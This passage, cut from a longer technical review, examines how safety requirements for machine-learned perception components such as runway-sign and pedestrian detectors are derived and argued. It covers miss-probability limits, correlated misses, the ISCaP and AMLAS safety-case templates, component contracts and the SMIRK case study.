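Pai turns the result into ten requirements, including a true miss probability of at most 0.124 and a recall of at least 0.9 on test data. One odd requirement limits the share of misses in a window to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. A window of twelve images may therefore contain at most two misses, although the confirmation rule tolerates six. Even if misses are independent, a detector that just meets the per-image miss limit of 0.1 would exceed two misses in about 11 percent of windows.

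### How many test images

To decide how many images a test of recall needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. This theorem limits the probability that an average over N independent samples lies further than ε from the true value:

P(|true − measured| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 10⁻³ probability that the estimate is off by more than ε. Solving for N gives 26,393 images. Using half the distance adds a safety margin, but the full distance would require only about 6,600 images.

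The inequality holds for any distribution, so it tends to require more data than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 0.1. The value of 10⁻³, the chance that a test misleads the developers, is also a choice. Pai matches it to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but it is unrelated to that objective, which is the rate at which the system may fail.

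The requirement that samples be independent may increase the amount of data needed more than either choice does. Twelve images from one approach to a sign show the same sign in nearly the same light, so they contain much less information than twelve images of different signs. At twelve images per approach, 26,393 images come from only 2,200 approaches. If developers count each approach as one sample, they need 26,393 approaches. Testing single images would then save little data, since showing directly, at the same level of confidence, that the component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take about 34,500 independent approaches without a missed sign.

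### Misses that come in runs

The binomial formula also assumes independence, and Pai accepts that real images violate this assumption, because successive camera images resemble each other and a network without memory tends to produce the same output for similar images.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) calls detections at nearby moments "highly correlated" and shows how a tracker can go wrong by assuming that misses are independent. In one recording from the KITTI driving data, a laser-based detector fails to detect a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. A tracker designed for independent misses, each with a probability of 0.05, would lower its estimate of the probability that the car exists from 0.999 to about 0.11, while a tracker that allows for lasting causes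 would lower it only to 0.875.

A simple calculation, which is not Pai's, shows how the assumption affects the runway example. Suppose that in one out of 1,000 approaches something, such as a low sun behind the sign, makes the sign hard to see throughout. The detector then has a 0.7 probability of missing the sign in each image. In all other approaches, that probability is 0.099.

| | Ordinary approaches | Hard approaches | All approaches |
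|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Miss probability per image | 0.099 | 0.7 | 0.0996 |
| Probability of missing the sign | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.88 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The average miss rate of 0.0996 per image meets the requirement, but the component misses the sign in 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches. This is more than four times the objective and 19 times what the binomial formula predicts from the average. The hard approaches account for 95 percent of the missed signs but less than 1 percent of the missed images.

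A recall test would not reveal this. Of 26,393 independent test images, about 26 would come from hard approaches. They would add about 16 misses to a total of about 2,600, which varies by about 50 through chance alone.

Assuming independence also makes strict objectives look easy to meet. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes a similar detector, notes that the system could need assurance level A or B if its output helped to steer an aircraft without a pilot. Level B applies to "hazardous" failures, for which the limit on large airplanes is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour instead of 10⁻³. If the component's share shrank in proportion, its objective would be 10,000 times stricter, but the binomial formula would lower the limit per image only from 0.124 to 0.031.

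Assuming that misses are independent understates the risk even more when a rule depends on consecutive misses. In the scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability of fourteen in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. With the mixture of ordinary and hard cases in the table, it is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, almost a billion times higher.

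### What the per-image figure is worth as evidence

Pai replies that the method assumes independence only to set requirements. Developers must verify all ten requirements on correlated data, including the first, which limits missed signs to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and they may not use the binomial model to do so. This answers the low-sun example, in which the detector passes the per-image requirement but the component fails the system-level one. Proper verification would reject that component.

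The drawback of this reply is that the safety claim now depends entirely on the test of whole approaches. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the best and worst cases, and that any component that meets the requirements will therefore meet the objective. This conclusion is true, but only because the first requirement repeats the objective. Without that requirement, the per-image requirements would not exclude the example.

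They can also reject a safe component. For example, a detector might miss each sign in the first four images, while the sign is still distant, and find it in the next eight. The detector would miss signs in a third of all images, far more than the permitted tenth, but the component would still confirm every sign.

If nothing is known about how misses cluster, a miss rate of 0.1 guarantees only a loose bound on lost signs. The component misses an average of 1.2 images per window and must miss at least seven to lose a sign, so it could lose up to 1.2/7, or 17 percent, of all signs. To guarantee the objective from the per-image miss rate alone, that rate would have to be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which means a recall above about 99.988 percent.

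The figure still gives developers a target before the rest of the system exists, and it helps them see whether misses cluster. In 10,000 recorded approaches, the component would miss 0.5 signs on average if the detector's misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1. The objective allows two missed signs. With the detector in the example, the component would miss about nine, so a test of this size would probably expose the problem even though the recall score looks fine.

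### Writing the hard cases into the requirement

Engineers can also account for hard cases when they set the requirement. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, do this for a robot that recognises unsafe areas with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. They note that areas hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next, so they reserve part of the permitted risk for contexts in which detection fails completely and choose a cautious detection probability for the others.

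For the runway signs, this could mean reserving half of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ for hard approaches. The limit for ordinary approaches would fall only from 0.124 to 0.111 per image. But a new requirement would limit conditions in which the detector persistently misses signs to fewer than one approach in 10,000. The example exceeds this limit by a factor of ten. Developers would have to look for such conditions deliberately, since a recall score gives almost no information about them.

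Where the conditions are known, developers can estimate a separate failure probability for each. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends splitting the data by common cause when failures depend on each other. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in cars, likewise allows the formula for going from single images to sequences to vary by condition.

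*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) turns the idea into a method for data collected during operation. The method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and counts successes and failures in each. It then combines the results into an overall figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. Each estimate has an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome. In one example, the uncertainty is 0.07 for the 26 observations from hard approaches and less than 0.0001 for the other 26,367. The separate estimates let an engineer see where there is little evidence, which a single average would not show.

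This works only for conditions that someone has thought to record. If nobody recorded fading, a faded sign on a fine day would count under "fine day", and the detector might still miss it in all twelve images. Herd and colleagues still assume a roughly constant failure probability within each situation, so runs of misses can remain a problem on a smaller scale.

Another option is to model runs of missed detections directly. *PEM* (2023) models detection as a Markov chain, in which the chance of finding an object depends on whether the detector found it a moment earlier, and fits a separate chain to data for each set of external conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* mentions other models of dependent failures but warns that their parameters are difficult to estimate when failures are rare. A good detector produces the least data on long runs of misses, which matter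 most.

### Starting from collisions

For cars, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, derive a limit on perception errors from a target for collisions. They put the rate of severe accidents for human drivers at one in 10⁵ hours and want an automated car to be 10 to 100 times better. In its simplest form, their model is:

collision rate = Σ (perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation)

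The sum covers errors that make the surroundings look safer than they are, such as a missed car, and errors that make them look more dangerous, such as a false alarm. For each type of error, a situation is dangerous if that error would cause a collision. The fuller model adds up the results for different speed ranges and types of driving. Oboril and colleagues conclude that, for following another car on German motorways, the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ to keep collisions to at most one in 10⁶ hours.

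In this derivation, an error counts only if it changes the car's decision. An error counts if the true distance to the car in front is below the required safety distance but the perceived distance is above it, whereas even a large error does not count if both distances are above it.

The multiplication again requires independence, this time between errors and situations. Heavy rain can violate this requirement because it makes the detector miss more cars and also lengthens the stopping distance. Separate calculations for wet and dry roads would help if there are enough data for both.

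### False alarms, robustness and other kinds of output

Oboril and colleagues could set false alarms aside because, in their motorway data, false alarms had noticeable consequences only if they lasted more than a second and caused persistent emergency braking. Pai leaves them out for simplicity, by considering only scenes that contain a sign. Confirming after a single detection would be the best rule if only missed signs counted, since it tolerates a detector that misses the sign in almost half of all images, but it would also let any single false detection set off the alert. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are "more optimistic than they should be" without false alarms and wrong classifications, and suggests a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

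The method does not yet cover robustness either, meaning correct answers on disturbed or abnormal images. Pai proposes dividing the permitted error between these images and normal ones but gives no figures. The calculation also assumes that the camera works properly and reproduces the scene faithfully, so it does not account for a dirty lens, which could spoil all twelve images at once.

Finally, the derivation applies to models that give a yes-or-no answer. Many models instead output a quantity, such as a distance or an angle, and are almost never exactly right. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes an "exceedance rate" for these models, which is the share of outputs whose error is above a set threshold. Each output then counts as a pass or a fail, and a safety objective can limit the share of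 fails. The thesis applies the method to a model that predicts changes in a helicopter's trajectory, as part of a system for aligning it with the runway. It sets separate limits for overall and local performance, because a good average can hide poor performance in some regions. It leaves the conversion to a failure probability per flight hour for future work.

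## The safety argument that links component claims to system claims

Pai's calculation connects one detector to one cockpit alert. Before a system enters service, engineers also have to set out such a connection as an argument that a reviewer can check. This linking argument is the part of a safety case that connects claims about a learned component to claims about the whole system.

Engineers in many industries draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A "goal" is a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city". A "strategy" explains how a goal follows from smaller goals, for example one for each hazard. The smallest goals rest on "solutions", which are pieces of evidence such as test reports. Other symbols record context and assumptions. Engineers can divide a large argument into modules, and a goal in one module can rely on a goal in another. The diagram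 shows which claim supports which, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the support is strong enough.

### Two safety cases with nothing between them

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues reviewed safety cases for automated driving. Some cases covered the whole vehicle and others a single trained model, but no argument connected the two levels in detail. For example, one template contained a sample claim that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 percent confidence, and a claim that the object detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that show them. The template did not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

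Another study started from the rule that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is on it, and derived a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. Salay and colleagues found this example compelling but thought it offered no general method. With such a method, an engineer could also work out how much the crash rate would rise if the error were 80 cm.

### ISCaP, from crashes down to single frames

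The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for linking component claims to system claims. Nearly every claim in it puts an upper bound on a probability, and each strategy is a formula that relates a claim's bound to the bounds in the claims below it. Engineers generalise from test results only at the bottom of the argument, and the rest is deductive.

The top claim limits the probability that, at a randomly chosen moment of driving, the car is in a crash caused by the component's misperceptions. Each moment corresponds to one frame, meaning one set of sensor data and the component's output for it, so the limit applies per frame. The limit rests on the assumption that every other part of the car works as designed.

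Engineers first divide this limit among hazardous misperception patterns. A pattern consists of a driving scenario in which a particular wrong action would cause a crash, and the sequences of misperceptions that would lead the car to take that action. In one of the paper's examples, a car is waiting to turn left as another approaches. It may turn too soon if the detector misses the oncoming car, or if it misplaces that car over several frames and so makes it seem slower. The patterns must not overlap, so their limits simply add up:

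total limit = residual + Σ (limit for each pattern)

The residual covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues describe the total as a "risk budget" that engineers can allocate to the patterns. The limit for each pattern is a product:

limit for a pattern = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is the probability that the component produces one of the dangerous sequences during the scenario, and the crash rate is the probability that a crash then follows. Engineers must also show, with fault trees, FMEA or simulation, that the pattern includes every misperception that could cause a crash in that scenario.

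The misperception rate depends on circumstances such as rain, lighting or the colour of the other car. ISCaP calls these perception-only conditions, because they make misperceptions more likely without restricting how the car drives. Engineers can find candidate conditions in the CV-HAZOP checklist. They estimate a separate misperception rate for each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs.

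A good detector produces dangerous sequences too rarely for them to be measured directly, so the last step of the argument uses errors in single frames. A "linking expression" converts the probability of a single-frame error into the probability of a dangerous sequence. This expression can differ between conditions. For example, rain disturbs each position measurement more or less independently, whereas a reflective car body disturbs all of them.

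For each of the resulting "risk-aware" metrics, testers take frames that match the scenario and the condition, and count only the errors that belong to the pattern. Ordinary recall would also count a missed car far from the vehicle's path. The paper's formula counts the frames without such an error, but the case study counts those with one, as the argument requires. When developers retrain the detector, they must measure these rates again, but the structure of the argument and the test data stay the same.

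### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, a stopped car ahead, for PointPillars, a network that finds objects in laser scans. The test data from KITTI represent clear summer days in a small German city.

The automated car drives at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, it begins to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped car and aims to stop 4 metres short of it. Its tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row, and the car then stops braking and may accelerate. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. At ten frames per second, this rounds up to five frames, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.

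The published figures are consistent with this. With 19.65 metres left, the car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 metres.

Gentle braking from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Salay and colleagues treated any 14 or more misses among these 55 as dangerous, in whatever order they come, and assumed that a crash always follows. The linking expression is again a binomial sum, in which p is the probability of missing the car in one frame:

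P(dangerous sequence) ≤ Σ C(55, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 14 to 55

They expected the detector to miss more cars in crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, so they made crowding a separate condition. To allow for chance variation in the test results, they added 2.58 standard errors to each measured miss rate.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
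| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses at that bound | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of encounters | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter with a stopped car. The case study assumes one encounter at every intersection, or one per 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames end an encounter. Multiplying this fraction by the per-encounter total gives the final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

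### Why the crowded scenes dominate

Crowded scenes account for 89 percent of the bound, although they make up only about 4 percent of encounters. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in normal ones, with three misses in 67 frames. The bound is high because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate, so it isn't evidence that the detector needs to improve in crowds.

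If the formula uses the measured rates instead of the upper bounds, the order reverses, and the probability of a dangerous sequence is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ in normal scenes and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in crowded ones. If the testers had found the same miss rate in 1,479 crowded frames, its upper bound would have been 0.059 instead of 0.110, and the total would have fallen to about a ninth of its value. The first step for crowded scenes is therefore to collect more of them for testing.

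The value of 0.110 is too low because it comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives about 0.154, which would make the total about 16 times as large.

### What the bound permits

The probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ applies to every frame. With one encounter per 500 metres, the bound permits about one crash per 5,000 km, or one in 125 hours at 40 km/h. That is 800 times the severe-accident rate that Oboril and colleagues assume for human drivers, but the comparison is rough because many collisions at city speeds are not severe.

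The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. With the measured miss rates, the same formulas give about one crash per 850,000 km. The test is too small to rule out either figure, so a safety case has to use the worse one.

Engineers can also use the formulas from the top down, to turn a target crash rate into a limit on the detector's miss rate. If this one pattern were allowed to cause crashes at the full accident rate of human drivers, the detector could miss the car in at most about 4.6 percent of frames. Its measured miss rate in normal scenes is 5.2 percent, so confirming this rate with more tests would not be enough. Developers would need a better detector, a different tracker or a less pessimistic definition of the dangerous pattern.

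### Independence, the residual and the rest of the car

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the binomial formula assumes independent misses. They consider this appropriate for typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, so they propose a separate linking expression for such cars. If one stopped car in 10,000 were of a kind the detector always missed, those cars alone would add 10⁻⁴ per encounter, as much as the entire bound.

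The definition of the pattern errs in the opposite direction, making the bound too high. The tracker loses the car only after nine misses in a row. If misses were independent, with a probability of 0.110 each, a run of nine among 55 frames would occur in roughly one encounter in ten million. Counting any 14 misses as a crash gives 2.06 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times as much. The case study does not show whether this error is larger than the one from assuming independence, which makes the bound too low.

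Salay and colleagues also call their analysis partial. It covers one pattern and only missed detections, not errors in the stopped car's position or speed. They leave the residual unknown, so the claim for the whole detector is "residual + 2.2 × 10⁻⁷", which is not a limit until the residual has a value. They suggest that the residual could be based on a US government list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves out 0.6 percent. This works only if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that stopped after hitting a pedestrian, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A list drawn from human crashes may not include such a situation.

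Another of their cases concerns the assumption that the rest of the car works as designed. A robotaxi was following a long bus with a joint in the middle. Its detector found both halves, but its tracker followed the front half and ignored the rear half, and the robotaxi drove into the back of the bus. Because the detector had found both halves, a risk-aware metric for it would have recorded no error. Engineers have to either make a separate safety argument for the tracker or treat the detector and tracker as one component.

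### AMLAS starts from requirements that already exist

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known template for the component's side of the argument. It sets out six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model, with a GSN pattern for each. It starts from a list of system safety requirements, including targets for acceptable risk, that other engineers have already produced. The top claim is that the component satisfies the requirements allocated to it in a defined environment.

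AMLAS explicitly assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof of this to the safety case for the overall system. They say the allocation must take into account whether another sensor or a human can catch the component's mistakes, in which case its requirements may be less strict. Engineers must also allow for people who trust the automation too much.

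In their example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. AMLAS requires developers to justify this translation and record the assumptions and trade-offs behind it, but it has no formula that relates the 10 percent to a crash rate. ISCaP has such formulas but leaves the quality of the data and the training to a separate argument about the model. Developers could therefore use the two templates together, with ISCaP supporting the requirements that AMLAS assumes to be correct and an AMLAS argument supporting the single-frame miss rates that ISCaP needs.

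Engineers can sometimes make the link at this level without calculating a crash rate. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) tied the measure of bounding-box accuracy for pedestrians directly to the safety goal, which led them to add a conservative processing step after the detector. They then expressed the argument that this step works as statements to be formally proved.

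### Contracts between components

ISCaP's top claim resembles an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may take for granted and what it promises in return. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the contract as a condition on every input i:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

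If the input satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G. Nobody can prove this for every possible camera image, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

Like Pai's sum, this probability depends on an unknown distribution of inputs, so Burton regards any measured failure rate as an approximation.

A guarantee can be more specific than an average error rate. Burton mentions a maximum number of successive errors, which would exclude long runs of misses that a recall figure does not show. Engineers need to know how the tracker and the brakes respond to choose that number, as in the calculation that led to 14 frames. Burton leaves it to other work to argue that the requirements themselves are adequate. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes the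 same division of work, in which a contract defines what specialists must argue for but does not supply the argument or the evidence.

Contracts are appealing because they can form a chain, in which the detector's guarantee satisfies an assumption of the controller, and so on up to the vehicle. *Pacti* (2023) describes a software tool that can calculate a missing contract in such a chain. In its example, a car has to respond correctly to an object at a crosswalk. The tool uses the contracts for the whole vehicle and the controller to calculate the minimum true-positive rates the detector must guarantee. The method needs a model of the controller that converts those rates into a probability of safe behaviour, and the result is only as good as that model.

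Contracts for controllers often lack the required assumptions about perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reviews the assumptions behind published guarantees for systems in which software controls physical equipment. Assumptions about perception appeared less often with safety guarantees than one would expect, and more regularly with guarantees of feasibility or performance. In one exception, the safety proof holds only if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m, and a test team can check a detector against that condition.

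### When an assumption fails

A contract's guarantee applies only while its assumptions are true. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) therefore divides the safety argument into two claims. The sufficiency claim is that the guarantee holds when the assumptions hold. The resilience claim is that the system still meets its requirements when the assumptions fail, for example because it detects the failure and switches the function off.

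Their example is a network that recognises signs for construction sites, so that an automated motorway system can hand control back to the driver. The network found 500 of 510 signs, a recall of 0.98. No measurements supported the main assumption, that the camera works normally, so they represented the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" by an expected probability of 0.91. They had no evidence for resilience, so they entered complete uncertainty, with an expected value of 0.5. For the overall claim, they calculated an expected probability of 0.98 with a lower bound of about 0.90.

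The lower bound is the more informative result. An ordinary weighted average of the same expected values gives 0.91 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The reported 0.98 appears to come from how the method fills in missing evidence, which in effect treats the unknown resilience as equal to the tested recall. If the system had no protection against a faulty camera, the figure would be about 0.89. Without evidence of resilience, a reviewer should not rely on the 0.98.

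CUBICS's separate estimates for each driving situation are contracts of this kind. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector, which found 65 percent of all people in images from a large driving dataset but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS counts missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead, whereas ISCaP counts only misses that belong to a dangerous pattern. A linking argument requires joining the contracts of several components, which remains future work.

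Herd and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a sound statistical model of a whole automated car. They observe that industry safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. ISCaP is more ambitious and takes a lot of work. In the stopped-car study, a single pattern needed a simulation study, an estimate of exposure, two sets of test data and an assumption about independence.

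### Systems without a correct answer to compare against

ISCaP also needs a true label for every test frame and a stable design around the component. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that may have neither, such as those built on large language models. Developers discover some of these models' abilities only after training. An outside supplier may change the model without notice, and there may be no agreed right answer to score an output against.

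Their proposal sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and provides templates for combining them. In a comparative argument, for example, developers show that a system is no worse than the process it replaces, which may be possible even when nobody can say how often the system is wrong. The case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

Such a classification helps a reviewer see what kind of reasoning a safety case uses, but the case still needs a linking argument that explains how a model's test results affect the harm the system can do. A comparison with existing practice provides little evidence of safety if nobody has measured how safe that practice is. For a car's object detector, testers can label the frames and engineers can freeze the model version, so a quantitative argument like ISCaP's is possible and easier to challenge.

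### Koopman's objection to a single total

The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that low total risk is not enough to make a system safe. Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptably safe when it meets a set of constraints, which will usually include a limit on total risk. Other constraints concern who bears the risk, whether the vehicle drives negligently, and whether it obeys the law. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman said that developers should optimise other objectives only after they have met every constraint.

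Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 200 of a region's 1,000 annual road deaths were pedestrians, the technology would reduce the total to 500, but 400 of those killed would be pedestrians. Many people would reject this result despite the lower total.

A risk budget can deal with this example if engineers divide it by group of victims and give pedestrians their own limit. ISCaP already sets a limit for each pattern, and Salay and colleagues suggest parallel arguments for different degrees of severity. Separate limits for each group would make the budget less flexible. Salay and colleagues see it as an advantage that a budget helps engineers study trade-offs between risks, but a constraint in Koopman's sense rules out some of those trade-offs. For example, safer motorway driving could not offset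 more missed pedestrians.

A budget could also include separate exposure figures for different districts. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged area. Most of the department's complaints were about robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. A car that stops in front of a fire engine because its software is too uncertain to proceed has not crashed, and may even have stopped to avoid a crash, so ISCaP's top claim does not cover the obstruction. Engineers would need a second top claim about obstruction, with its own scenarios and patterns.

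A budget for perception errors cannot cover some safety constraints, however finely engineers divide it. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Koopman defines a safety case as an argument that safety engineering has ensured that a system meets all its safety constraints, and he includes legal restrictions and non-negligent driving among them. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of driving software that developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A car can break the law in this way even when its detector correctly recognises every stop sign. Koopman and Widen argue that such software would probably remain unacceptable even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions.

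## How safety requirements shape data, training and model outputs

A limit such as Pai's, of one missed image in ten, sets how well the finished model must perform. Developers still have to decide which images to collect, which mistakes to penalise most during training, and what the model should report when its answer is uncertain. A safety requirement can guide all of these decisions, but the evidence from each supports only a narrow claim about the system.

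### A data specification for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, started from one rule: an automated car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives on British roads, in daylight and varying weather, at up to 60 km/h. They assumed braking that takes off about 20 km/h every second and concluded that the car must decide to stop 50 metres before the crossing. By these figures braking alone takes only 25 metres, which leaves about 1.5 seconds for recognising the pedestrian and making the decision. The object detector must therefore do the following:

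- identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it when the car is 50 metres away
- miss none of them in more than one frame out of five
- place each of them within 50 cm of their true position.

Gauerhof and colleagues based the limit of one frame in five on the next component in the chain, which ignores changes that last a single frame. They chose 50 cm by judging how much margin a pedestrian needs. They did not derive either figure from a target for collisions.

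The detector must also work in every situation within the ODD, even with expected equipment faults such as a scratched lens. These requirements determine what the data must contain.

| Property | Requirement for the data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Road scenes from a car's viewpoint, taken by a similar camera in a similar position, with British types of crossing and pedestrian | The car will meet such scenes in use |
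| Complete | A range of weather, light, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people and camera faults | The detector must work in all of these conditions |
| Accurate | A label for every pedestrian, with a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10 percent too large | Wrong labels teach the model to miss people and distort the test of the 50 cm limit |
| Balanced | No relevant class or feature much rarer than the others | Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases |

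If a labeller's box cuts off an outstretched arm, a detector can match the box closely and still misplace the edge of the person's body by more than 50 cm.

Gauerhof and colleagues then compared JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, with their list. The cameras were suitable, but JAAD has no British crossings, no umbrellas, no running pedestrians and no fog, although the ODD includes fog. Most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres. Their detector was also weakest on people who appear small in the image, as distant people do. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed people over several false-alarm settings, was 7.5 percent for fully visible people 200 to 400 pixels tall and 46.8 percent for those 50 to 75 pixels tall.

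A dataset that meets such a list supports the claim that a test score applies to the stated driving conditions. It does not show that the score is good enough, and checking the data against the list will not reveal a missing feature if the list omits it too. The list is also vague about quantities. All five completeness requirements specify a "sufficient range" of examples, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a dataset passes.

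### SMIRK, from one rule to a tested detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) replaced the word "sufficient" with concrete ranges for properties such as distance and walking speed. Their system, SMIRK, automatically brakes a car for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. They published its code, its data and a full AMLAS safety case for its learned component. They limited its operational design domain (ODD) to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

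SMIRK must brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. If it misses someone, the driver can usually still brake. If it brakes hard for something else, which the team calls ghost braking, the driver can do almost nothing. The learned component therefore has limits on both missed pedestrians and false detections. These limits apply once the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision. Borg and colleagues adapted most of them from earlier work, including that of Gauerhof and colleagues, and checked that they suited SMIRK, but did not derive them from a collision target.

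The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people, varying their speed, angle of movement and starting distance. Another 100 scenarios contain plain shapes such as cones and cubes, for which the car must not brake. Only three of the eight people appear in the training data. The developers tested the model on two others, and a separate team ran the final test on the last three: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Splitting the data by person avoids the weakness of a random split, which would have put the same people in the training and test data.

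The detector is a small version of the YOLOv5 network. It gives a confidence value with each detection, and the developers set the threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections within the limit on their own data. In the final test, the false detection rate was twice the limit. Adding a second network, which rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, brought the rate within the limit but made the component miss more pedestrians.

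| Final test | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections, within 80 m | 0.1% of images | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in five successive images, within 80 m | 3% of sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row is less clear. Under the written requirement, at most 1 percent of sequences may fail, but the limit in the test report is 3 percent. The measured failure rate, 2.3 percent, meets only the second limit. The misses also cluster. With the filter, the component misses about 2 percent of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, only about 0.4 percent of sequences would contain two or more.

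In the published results for each simulated person, the filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. He appears at that range in roughly 29,000 images, so the component misses him in nearly 9 percent of them, although its average miss rate is well below the 7 percent limit. This is probably because his work clothes differ too much from those of the three people in the training data. The requirements for balance mention age and gender but not clothing. SMIRK never reconsiders an object once the filter has rejected it, so one wrong rejection could leave a pedestrian without automatic braking for the rest of the approach.

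The number of false detections is also hard to interpret, because the test counts a detection as false if the overlap between the reported box and the true box is less than half of their combined area. The filter rejected every plain shape, so the 23 remaining false detections came from real pedestrians whose boxes fitted badly. Braking would be correct if such a pedestrian were about to be hit.

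In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK always began to brake at the earliest permitted moment, and it avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the two drives that ended in a collision, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape. The construction worker appeared in only four of the 25 drives, too few to show SMIRK's higher miss rate for him.

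These results support the claim that the component meets its limits on average in this simulator, but not that it would do so on real roads. Borg and colleagues point out that the simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the data include very few things that a detector could mistake for a pedestrian.

### Weighting dangerous errors in training

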